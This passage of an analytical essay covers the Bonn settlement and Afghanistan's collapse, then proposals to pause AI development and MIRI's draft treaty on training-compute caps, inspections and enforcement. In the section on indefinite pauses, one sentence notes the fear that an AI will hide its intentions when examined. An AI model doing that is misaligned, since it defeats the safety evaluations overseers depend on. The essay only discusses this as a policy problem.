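Few peace agreements keep to their timetable this closely. Yet a clear description of the end state was not enough to make Afghanistan a stable state by 2005.

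One of two weaknesses already visible at Bonn was enforcement. The delegates asked the UN to authorise a foreign force for Kabul, and a few thousand troops arrived, but they did not operate outside the capital area until late 2003. Elsewhere, power stayed with local commanders, many of whom the Americans had paid to fight the Taliban.

The other weakness was that no one at the talks represented the Taliban, who still held the southern city of Kandahar when the talks opened. Excluding them made sense at the time, because they had sheltered the planners of the September 11 attacks and looked defeated. While Karzai was discussing a surrender with Taliban leaders that December, Rumsfeld ruled out any deal that would let their leader, Mullah Omar, live in freedom. Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN diplomat who ran the conference, later regretted that nobody had brought the Taliban into the settlement. They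 might have refused to take part, or joined the settlement and wrecked it. But they had support in the south and east and could shelter in Pakistan, so leaving them out was safe only if they stayed defeated, and from about 2003 they were attacking again.

### Twenty years in one-year pieces

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to oversee reconstruction spending. SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) draws on more than 760 interviews with officials, officers and aid workers, and came out the month Kabul fell. By then the United States had spent $145 billion on rebuilding the country and $837 billion on the war, though SIGAR's closing report later put the cost of the war at $763 billion. More than 2,400 American troops, 1,100 allied troops and at least 66,000 Afghan troops had died. So had more than 48,000 Afghan civilians, a figure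 SIGAR considered a likely undercount.

Ryan Crocker, who reopened the American embassy in early 2002, recalled that Karzai, the interim leader, had started with "no military, no police, no civil service". Between 2001 and 2004 the United States did not try to supply much of this. A former senior State Department official described the policy as minimalism and said that you would have to be crazy to get ambitious in Afghanistan. The Bonn institutions were set up on schedule in those years, when their main sponsor was least willing to invest in them.

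The Americans had come to destroy al-Qaeda, but their aims grew. They decided that al-Qaeda would return if the Taliban did, so they also had to defeat the Taliban, a movement with roots in Afghan villages. To win over the villages they needed a government that people trusted, so corrupt officials became an enemy as well. SIGAR had found earlier that removing those officials would mean "dismantling major pillars of support for the government itself". A senior NATO official said that the first draft of the new American military strategy in 2009 did not mention al-Qaeda.

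The tasks also depended on one another in a circle. Security could not improve without jobs to draw fighters away from the war. Most jobs would have to come from farming, and farmers needed roads to get crops to market, but crews could not build roads without security. If one task stalled, money spent on the others achieved little. Officials tended to conclude that they needed more of everything, and from 2009 to 2011 they tried an 18-month surge of troops, civilians and cash. American troop numbers reached about 100,000. When security failed to improve, a decade of withdrawals began.

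SIGAR found that the mission "could be described as 20 one-year reconstruction efforts". Officials could not plan more than a year ahead, and they seldom stayed long enough to finish even a one-year plan. SIGAR describes this turnover as "annual lobotomies", after which newcomers repeated old mistakes. Agencies measured success by projects completed and dollars spent, which favoured work that officials could finish before going home. No agency was in a position to plan further ahead. The State Department was supposed to lead but had too few people, with only 7,900 foreign service officers. The Pentagon had the planners and the money but was not suited to building a civilian government.

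The plans for Iraq rested on assumptions that failed within weeks, while the Americans in Afghanistan had time to find out that theirs were wrong, and often did. But the people who learned this kept leaving, and SIGAR found that later officials drew down troops and aid even when they could see that the Afghan government was not coping.

The effort improved health and literacy. Life expectancy rose from 56 to 65, deaths of children under five fell by more than half, and literacy rose by 28 percentage points among young men and 19 among young women. But economic growth rose and fell with foreign aid, and donors still supplied nearly 80% of government spending in 2018. A government that depends this heavily on donors can lose most of its budget because of a vote in another country's legislature, even if it holds elections, passes laws and runs schools.

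### An army that needed its sponsor

The security forces were the most expensive part of the design. The United States allocated nearly $90 billion to them from 2002 to create an independent, self-sustaining force, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). The force had 300,000 members on paper. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that it collapsed in August 2021 during an 11-day offensive.

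In February 2020 the Trump administration had agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all foreign troops by May 2021, in return for promises about terrorism and talks with other Afghans. The Afghan government had no seat at those negotiations, just as the Taliban had had none at Bonn eighteen years earlier, though both sides would have to live under each settlement. Joe Biden postponed the deadline by a few months but kept to the withdrawal. SIGAR judged that the two presidents' decision to pull out troops and contractors was "the single most important factor" in the collapse, because the Afghan forces still could not sustain themselves.

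Afghan soldiers held scattered outposts that often depended on aircraft for supplies, for evacuating the wounded and for support under attack. American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the February agreement. The Afghan air force could have filled part of the gap, but the foreign contractors who maintained its aircraft left with the troops. American planners had not expected the air force to be self-sufficient before 2030. Once supplies and air support stopped coming, many units surrendered or made deals with the Taliban.

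The Afghan government had done little to prepare for this. Myers (2022) reported in *Afghan government didn't think US would actually leave, report finds* that SIGAR also concluded Afghan leaders did not believe the Americans would go. Their disbelief is easier to understand given that the United States had spent two decades announcing timelines and then staying. It also gave the government little reason to find other ways to pay for its army, or to offer the Taliban serious concessions while it still had something to bargain with.

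SOF News' *SIGAR Report*, a summary of SIGAR's 2023 study, says that the withdrawal accelerated a collapse whose causes went back much further than the final two years. The withdrawal and the older causes can both explain the collapse, because a force may be so dependent on its sponsor that it will fall whenever the sponsor leaves. The date of departure then determines when it falls.

### How much two cases can support

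Libya and Afghanistan differ in too many ways to credit the gap between three years and twenty to the Bonn Agreement. Libya had oil and about six million people, while Afghanistan was one of the world's poorest countries and had several times as many people. More importantly, Afghanistan had foreign soldiers throughout, but Libya had no foreign force to keep order between the end of the NATO campaign and the split of 2014. The soldiers may explain Afghanistan's extra years better than its constitution does.

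The two cases support a narrower conclusion. Libya shows that removing a government can do harm when nobody has arranged for enforcement afterwards, even if there is a timetable for elections and the first election goes well. Afghanistan shows that a written end state, even one carried out almost on schedule, is not enough if it depends on outside support that may stop or excludes a party able to overturn it. Afghanistan had both defects, and they made each other worse. Because the Taliban were outside the settlement and fighting it, the government needed foreign troops, and the Taliban could wait for those troops to leave.

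Some critics of the withdrawal argue that a few thousand American troops could have kept the republic going for many more years. They may be right, but if so, the republic was not stable by itself. The yearly chance of breakdown, h, was fairly low while the Americans stayed and close to one when they left, so twenty years of survival were little evidence that the republic would outlast their departure.

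Many of the former officials who spoke to SIGAR for its *Final Report* (2025) thought that success, measured against America's goals, may never have been achievable with any strategy or any amount of money. SIGAR also warns against assuming that better technique can make up for "fundamental flaws in a mission's premise". If the officials are right, a more inclusive conference at Bonn or a longer planning cycle would have changed only how the mission failed, and perhaps when. Their view is hard to test, and people who ran a failed policy have some reason to say that success was impossible. A fuller account may come from the Afghanistan War Commission (2026), which Congress set up to study the whole war. It had conducted 381 interviews by the end of July 2026 and is due to publish its findings in August 2027.

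## Pausing AI development: what is supposed to happen during and after the pause

Supporters of a pause on AI development usually intend it to be temporary. Since 2023, campaigners and legislators have proposed several ways to end one. The best-known early proposal set a minimum length in months, and later ones set conditions about safety, public consent or the readiness of a regulator. Few of the later proposals specify who would decide whether the conditions have been met.

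### The six-month letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that thousands of people signed. The signers asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't do this quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later Senate bill, quotes the request for a pause.

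The letter also proposed that, during the pause, labs and outside experts write shared safety protocols, independent experts audit them, and governments speed up regulation. The pause was to last at least six months, but the signatories did not explain what would justify extending it past that or who would decide to end it.

No major lab agreed to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so OpenAI may have met the letter's main demand without intending to. Google announced in May that it was training its Gemini model. In July Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI.

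That September, people who mostly shared the letter's fears held an online debate about pausing. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* in Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for one. The letter was vague enough to attract a great many signatures, and these participants had signed it to support various stronger positions. Most of them thought that the labs needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway, and that chips would keep improving in the meantime.

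### Tests of safety and consent

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, rejects a fixed term for the pause. In its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the pause lasts until there is a technical and democratic consensus that people "know how to develop frontier AIs safely". Later, the same page sets a stricter condition, that development resumes when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". The first condition could be met decades before the second, just as engineers agree that airliners are safe enough to fly without having strictly proved it.

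PauseAI has thought more than most about the pause itself. It would have an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, approve some training runs so that safety researchers could learn from larger systems. If alignment research still made no progress, people could try to use other technologies to raise human intelligence. A treaty would bind states, and those that broke it would face economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action.

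In October 2025 FLI organised a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. The statement asks for less than PauseAI does, because companies could keep building larger models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence.

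The two conditions are hard to apply. Many of the scientists best able to judge a system's safety are employed by the companies that want to build it, so the result of a poll could depend on whether it included them. It is also unclear which public has to agree, since voters in one country might accept a risk to people everywhere. And one condition can be met without the other. Most scientists consider genetically modified food safe to eat, but much of the public doesn't.

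### A pause that ends when an office opens

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, answers more of these questions than its predecessors. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

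So the bill has an interim state, an end state and, in effect, a certifier. But the pause ends once the department has hired its staff and published its rules, which could happen before anyone has learned how to align a powerful system. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving lax rules, while one who liked it could extend it for years by leaving some posts unfilled.

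It is also unclear how much could resume. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the bill separately outlaws any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to do this. Under Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system also counts as superintelligent if it merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some leading models arguably do already. Read literally, the bill would follow the temporary pause with a permanent ban on many of the same systems. The sponsors might accept that, but the department would then have very little advanced AI to charter.

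Six months earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a different way to end a pause. Their bill would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress would clearly decide when the moratorium ended, but a deadlocked Congress would prolong it by doing nothing.

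| Proposal | What stops | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI letter (2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Nobody named |
| PauseAI | The largest general models | Consensus, or proof, that frontier AI can be safe | An agency approves single training runs; nobody named for the pause as a whole |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named |
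| Data centre bill (March 2026) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | A new law that expressly ends it | Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | The new department is staffed and has set rules | In effect, the department |

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the September bill unlikely to pass Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement.

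### Krueger's burning house

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who wants to stop AI development, argued in 2026 that people do not need to settle what happens during and after a pause before it begins. He compared the situation to a house fire, which you put out before deciding whether to go on living in the house. You then check that nothing is still smouldering and look at the damage, including any you caused while fighting the fire. You work out how it started and whether you need an alarm, another extinguisher or a timer for the stove. You decide whether to light the burner again only after you have done all this.

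His reasons are partly tactical. People who agree on stopping may want very different roles for AI in society, and arguing about those roles now would divide them. He also thinks that everybody should have a say in what follows, and that the public needs time to learn enough about AI to contribute. He would welcome a plan, and would worry about not having one if the uncertainty prevented a pause.

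Krueger cares more about using a pause for social reform than for technical research, which is what most people he talks to think about. He wants a reckoning with whatever brought humanity so close to destroying itself, and new processes that set the pace and direction of AI by collective interest rather than competition. He also wants societies to get better at understanding their situation and making decisions, because he sees failures in these areas as the core of the race. He also suggests a bill of rights for the information age. People could speak to a human at any large company, appeal important decisions to a human, avoid manipulative technology and refuse to create an account. The law would protect their likenesses and stop AI from impersonating them. Companies would have to pay for the data they use, and people could opt out.

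I think he is right about the coalition. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the 2025 statement. Signing it didn't require them to agree on a bill of rights for the information age, and they probably wouldn't.

The comparison with a fire works less well for what comes next. Once a fire is out, the firefighters go home and the owner gets the house back. A pause must be maintained every day, against companies with idle chips and governments that suspect one another. Somebody must therefore have powers over data centres and chip sales from the start, and whoever holds them will be well placed to decide what follows. Since starting a pause involves deciding who runs it, that question can't really be postponed, though it seems fine to postpone the question of what AI is for.

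The danger is greatest when one party can act before the others have agreed on what comes next. Libya's rebels agreed on removing Gaddafi, but afterwards the brigades that had occupied Tripoli's public buildings had more influence than the voters. With AI, the party that acts first might be the agency running the pause, companies with good lobbyists, or a country that never joined. Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, expected that lifting a pause would become a culture war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research. She also expected progress in countries that hadn't paused to set the real deadline.

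Muhammad Amir goes further in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He doubts that states would sustain a pause, because each would have to give up an advantage today without being able to check that its rivals had done the same. He would rather write rules now that help each side whatever the others do, such as crisis hotlines and a requirement that a human authorise any lethal force. Hotlines fit that description well, but the rule on lethal force fits it less well. Amir notes that AI cuts crisis decisions from hours to minutes, and a general who fears losing those minutes has a reason to leave the human out.

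Biologists once paused some experiments before they knew what the eventual rules should be, but they planned how the rules would be written. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg wrote a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the US National Institutes of Health to set up a committee to write guidelines. The scientists met in February 1975, the guidelines came out in 1976, and the work continued under them. The field was small and depended heavily on public money, so researchers had good reason to follow the funder's rules. AI companies don't need government grants, but supporters of a pause could still announce at the outset who will meet, when, and who will write the rules.

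### A pause that nobody lifts

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of MIRI's agenda) put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%. He meant legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Governments might impose such a pause openly. They might also keep extending a temporary one, as Germany did in effect after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month nuclear moratorium turned into a phase-out. Or regulation might become so strict that it was almost equivalent to a ban, as with nuclear power in the United States, which is legal but has had roughly flat capacity since 1990.

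Barnett expected an AI pause to be extended by default, because he saw no way to prove that a new system is safe. Many people fear that an AI will hide its intentions when examined. This is a problem for PauseAI, which answers the worry about pausing too long by stating clearly when development should resume. If resuming requires proof of safety that nobody can supply, the pause won't end, however clearly the condition is stated.

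A very long pause would delay new medicines and a great deal of wealth. Barnett also thought it would need increasingly harsh enforcement. Judging by the human brain, training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023, and the price keeps falling. Sustaining a ban for more than a few decades might therefore require something like a global police state.

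Alexander considered this fear silly, though he took its description of the problem seriously. He argued that treaties usually fail because nobody signs them or they don't work, and that people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it restricted their laptops and gaming machines. He guessed that even drastic limits on computing would delay advanced AI only from about 2040 to 2070. Still, he was not fully reassured. He wrote that Californians a century ago would have thought only a police state could stop people from building houses, yet California has since come close to doing so by ordinary means.

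Alexander also thought never getting AI would be dangerous. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought a century without it had a better than even chance of ending in death or steep social decline. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because a society can recover from decline but not from extinction. But they explain why someone who fears AI might want only short pauses.

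If only a police state could keep a ban going, and hardly any government would accept a police state, then the ban is more likely to collapse than to last forever. Barnett's argument therefore partly supports the opposite worry, that a ban would end too soon.

### A pause that breaks

Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years. PauseAI quotes Belrose's warning about what this would mean for a pause that did not restrict chip development. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the pause ended all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately.

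PauseAI replies that it would pause hardware improvements too, and that development should not resume until safe AI is possible. The second part of the reply only covers a pause that ends on purpose. If a pause collapses because a government walks out, development resumes without anyone checking whether alignment is solved.

Under a cap on training compute, better chips would accumulate unused, but developers could still use better algorithms to train more capable models below the limit. Barnett cited an estimate from computer vision that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. At that rate, a decade brings roughly thirteen halvings, a factor of about 10,000, and a legal run of 10^25 operations could do what had once taken 10^29. A pause would presumably slow this down, since researchers would have fewer large models to experiment on, but even at half the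 speed the factor is about 100. To address this, PauseAI would also ban models that it expects to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, though it admits that capabilities are hard to predict before training.

Raising the compute cap gradually would prevent a sudden jump from the hardware accumulated during a pause. Doubling the cap every year, for example, would spread a sixteenfold increase over four years. But someone would still need to control the cap, and Belrose expected pressure to lift a pause quickly to grow as other countries caught up.

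Nuclear testing shows that a single moratorium can justify both the worry that a pause will break down and the worry that it will become permanent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. In 1963 the same three states signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. Barnett correctly counts this as a temporary halt that became permanent, though the halt broke down before the treaty was signed.

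### Pausing later, or in steps

Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous. Alignment researchers could then study the most capable models and learn more per month than they would during an earlier pause. The length would depend on the lead over less careful rivals. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for slightly less than two years and still finish first. A leading lab could also pause alone, using up its own lead. A surgical pause would avoid an indefinite halt and leave little time for an overhang to build up.

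Nobody knows when AI is about to become dangerous, or exactly how far behind the rivals are. Timing a pause may also be getting harder. Reason reports a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was used in the research itself. If progress is twice as fast, there is half as much time between a warning sign and the danger it warns of.

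Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would tie a halt to an activity instead of a date. It would stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, until people had more control over the situation. Someone would have to judge when they had enough control. Casar thinks the bill might win some Republican support.

Holden Karnofsky proposed a more gradual exit in 2023, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. (He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) If it were up to him, the whole world would pause general improvements in AI and in the hardware and algorithms that drive them. The pause would end once it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would start again before developers went beyond that point. He thought this cycle could continue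 for decades. It would require evidence only about the next step, which is much less than proof that AI is safe, and small steps would release any overhang gradually. But it would also need scientists who can spot dangerous capabilities early and a regulator willing to repeatedly refuse developers permission to continue.

But Karnofsky doubted that campaigning for a pause would produce this one, and he was unsure about the partial pauses it might produce instead. He thought an American law against training runs beyond the current frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support and the implicit aim of waiting for a convincing scientific way to bound the risks. Even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined, the law would show the world how seriously the United States took the danger. Executive orders that the next president would probably cancel, with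 patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms, seemed to him worse than nothing. He held both opinions with little confidence.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is closer to the version he liked, since it is a statute and sets its limit in training compute. But its pause could end without any scientific finding about risk. Congress could fix this by also requiring such a finding before the pause ends and naming the body that must make it.

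## A treaty that caps training compute: the MIRI draft agreement

An American statute can't stop a laboratory in Shenzhen, so a lasting pause would need an international agreement. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles would turn the long moratorium that MIRI favours into binding rules. The researchers give precedents for each article, mostly from arms control. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet, and offer the text so that governments have something ready if that changes.

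The draft is detailed enough to read like a constitution. It covers who makes decisions, who can block them and how the agreement ends.

### Two governments and a technical body

The highest authority is an Executive Council, which begins with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others later. It sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of the technical staff and approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites. It decides by consensus, so either government can block a decision. Council members pay for the common budget.

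Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, tests new models and maintains the technical rules. Either Council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency, its Director-General can change a compute limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other countries can join, which lets them keep using AI chips under supervision but gives them no vote. They can recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore, and attend a review conference every three years.

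The draft agreement would prohibit using more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, so a company in Texas would need a Chinese official's signature. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list for these runs. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

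The upper limit is a tenth of the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. It is also less than the compute used to train some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using models trained before the agreement, however large. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the team chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the sensible thing is to brake. It still calls the limit a gamble, because 10^24 operations might be enough to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts.

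Limits on training are hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are, so the draft requires governments to put any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would have to stay hidden for about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

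Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site with 10,000 chips, while a site with fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. The draft's deadlines for finding these sites aren't quite consistent. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the timetable in an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways of spreading training across many sites. Some of this work could continue under supervision, and the rest would be illegal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to follow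 many of them. The article leaves the technical body to decide exactly which research is dangerous. A team member wrote online that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

### From a world agency to a council of two

The draft replaced a more centralised one. Earlier in 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website carried the earlier treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would have created an International Superintelligence Agency of all member states, which would have been the main inspector. The agency's council would have had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and would have decided most matters by majority vote.

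The notes to that version already mentioned its main drawback, that governments might not trust an international body with so much authority. Under the November draft, the technical body coordinates, while the United States and China monitor each other with their own intelligence services. This requires less of both governments and is probably easier to sign.

The new version also removes the only neutral judge. Under the earlier version, eight of fifteen members could send inspectors to a suspicious building in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. Now an inspection like that needs consensus on the Council, so the country that owns the building can refuse. The Council also decides whether a country has broken the agreement, and if that decision also needs consensus, the accused country can block it. When one founder accuses the other, the procedure can therefore end without a ruling, with each government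 holding a different intelligence report. Small states are easier to judge, since neither founder has the same reason to protect them.

An earlier draft treaty, from 2023, had also proposed a ban above 10^24 operations, with regulation starting at 10^21. It was much shorter and only committed its signatories to negotiate an agency, rather than setting one up. But it allowed the future agency to lift the ban if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. That is a vague test and a dangerous job to give a regulator, but the draft at least specified who would decide. None of the fifteen articles of the 2025 draft contains an equivalent provision.

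### Why a fixed cap loosens by itself

Better algorithms would weaken this cap, as they would any limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, over ten years without restrictions. MIRI thinks more recent data show a much faster trend.

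The agreement's limits would fail well before the ten years were up. After 4.2 years the improvement would reach a factor of 100, the ratio between the two thresholds. A run that needed no permission could then produce a model as capable as one from a 10^24 run on the agreement's first day, and 16 hidden H100s could train such a model in a week instead of two years. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would also have to shrink threefold each year, reaching 0.6 of a chip after three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

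The MIRI draft agreement therefore proposes banning the research, though it admits that such bans are normally a bad idea. No ban would stop all of it, so the table shows what would happen at several rates of progress. Only the top row is estimated from data. The other rows illustrate a ban that works partly or well.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | After 10 years | After 30 years | Years until a 10^22 run matches a 10^24 run at the start |
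|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (no ban) | 59,000× | 200 trillion× | 4 |
| 1.5× | 58× | 190,000× | 11 |
| 1.2× | 6× | 240× | 25 |
| 1.1× | 2.6× | 17× | 48 |

So if alignment takes thirty years to solve, the original thresholds will last that long only if the ban holds progress below about 17% a year. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get little warning of another such discovery. A different approach to AI might hardly need specialised chips, which would make the limits almost useless.

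The limits therefore have to keep coming down, and the voting rules make this harder. Under the consensus rule, either founder can veto every reduction, which weakens the agreement as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues present the rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement, which it would be if a run of a given size always carried the same risk.

Recent AI progress appears to have made the research ban harder to enforce. The draft concentrates on training and leaves people free to use old models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if developers trained an AI that could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would also need to control how people used it, which would be more invasive. METR's November 2026 estimate of AI-assisted progress at Anthropic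 suggests that developers have at least come close. If governments signed the agreement now, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using an existing model to invent better algorithms. That is much harder than checking whether a data centre is training a new model, because training with 2025 methods needs far faster connections between chips than running an existing model does.

### Force, and when it has to stop

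Because the chips would still exist, a government that broke the agreement could act quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in under three hours. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and the chip factories, which a government that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the benefits of running today's AI were worth a shorter warning time, provided that monitoring was good and other states were willing to intervene.

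Under Article XII, if a state has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or about to start, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It doesn't need the Council's permission. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency the state must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Abecassis has since described the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

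The article specifies in unusual detail when an attack must end. The attacker has to publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the coalition verifies that the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat is over. The article prohibits permanent occupation and using an attack as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or seizing resources. The Council reviews the attack afterwards. Under such a clause, Britain, France and the United States would have had to say publicly by about the second day of their intervention in Libya whether Benghazi was safe.

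The draft is weakest when the targeted government survives and still wants the technology. One precedent for Article XII is Iraq in the 1990s, where UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of weapons after the Gulf War and the United States led a bombing campaign in 1998 when Iraq would not cooperate. That campaign was also limited, but it didn't end the dispute, and five years later the United States invaded, giving the same weapons as its main public reason. The draft could make such an escalation illegal, but it can't remove the motive, because a state can rebuild a bombed data centre.

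It is also unclear whether the article could work between the founders. Signatories promise not to retaliate against measured action, but a nuclear-armed government is unlikely to hold back while its rival destroys its data centres, and countries that never signed aren't bound by the promise.

### The end of the agreement

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. A member may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is standard treaty language. More unusually, during those 12 months it must permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or move them out of its territory to a recipient the Council approves. It remains subject to Article XII after leaving.

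If the United States gave notice because it wanted to build more powerful AI, it would have to spend a year destroying its own data centres or shipping the chips somewhere China found acceptable. By the time it was free to build, it would no longer have the hardware. No government leaving for this reason would do that voluntarily. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem. They point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme, and a team member wrote online that they had little confidence in these particular terms. The commentary suggests stronger versions, such as switches that would let each founding country permanently shut off the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries. These would work better because they don't depend on the departing state's cooperation, although the switches would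 also be a tempting target for hackers.

An amendment could end the halt for everyone. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect when the Council agrees on it, so the United States or China can block any change, but no other country can stop a change they both support. Brazil or India could give up the right to build advanced AI on the understanding that nobody would build it, and later learn that the United States and China had decided to go ahead. In the earlier version, any member state could reject an amendment, so a single small country could have kept the halt going forever.

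The articles contain no test for when to lift the restrictions. In the main text, Scher and colleagues list conditions that governments might set: an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to do the building. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. Scher and colleagues call the details "open to debate". They don't specify whose consensus would count, who would own the project, what its budget would be, or who could shut it down.

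The halt could also end without anyone deciding to end it. The technical body can raise the training limits without an amendment if neither founder objects, so developers might approach superintelligence in small steps. The last step would still need an amendment, because Article I forbids superintelligence itself.

Appendix C outlines a possible path in six stages, which the researchers offer as an illustration, not a recommendation. The first four lead up to the agreement, and in the fifth people do the research that would make superintelligence safe. The sixth, "Safe implementation of superintelligence", is one sentence long: "The world implements the solutions discovered above and maintains safety and coordination mechanisms." It doesn't say who would maintain these mechanisms, whereas Russell's 1946 proposal was more specific about who would guard the uranium. MIRI's summary of the agreement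 omits this stage and ends with the halt providing "breathing room" for research and coordination.

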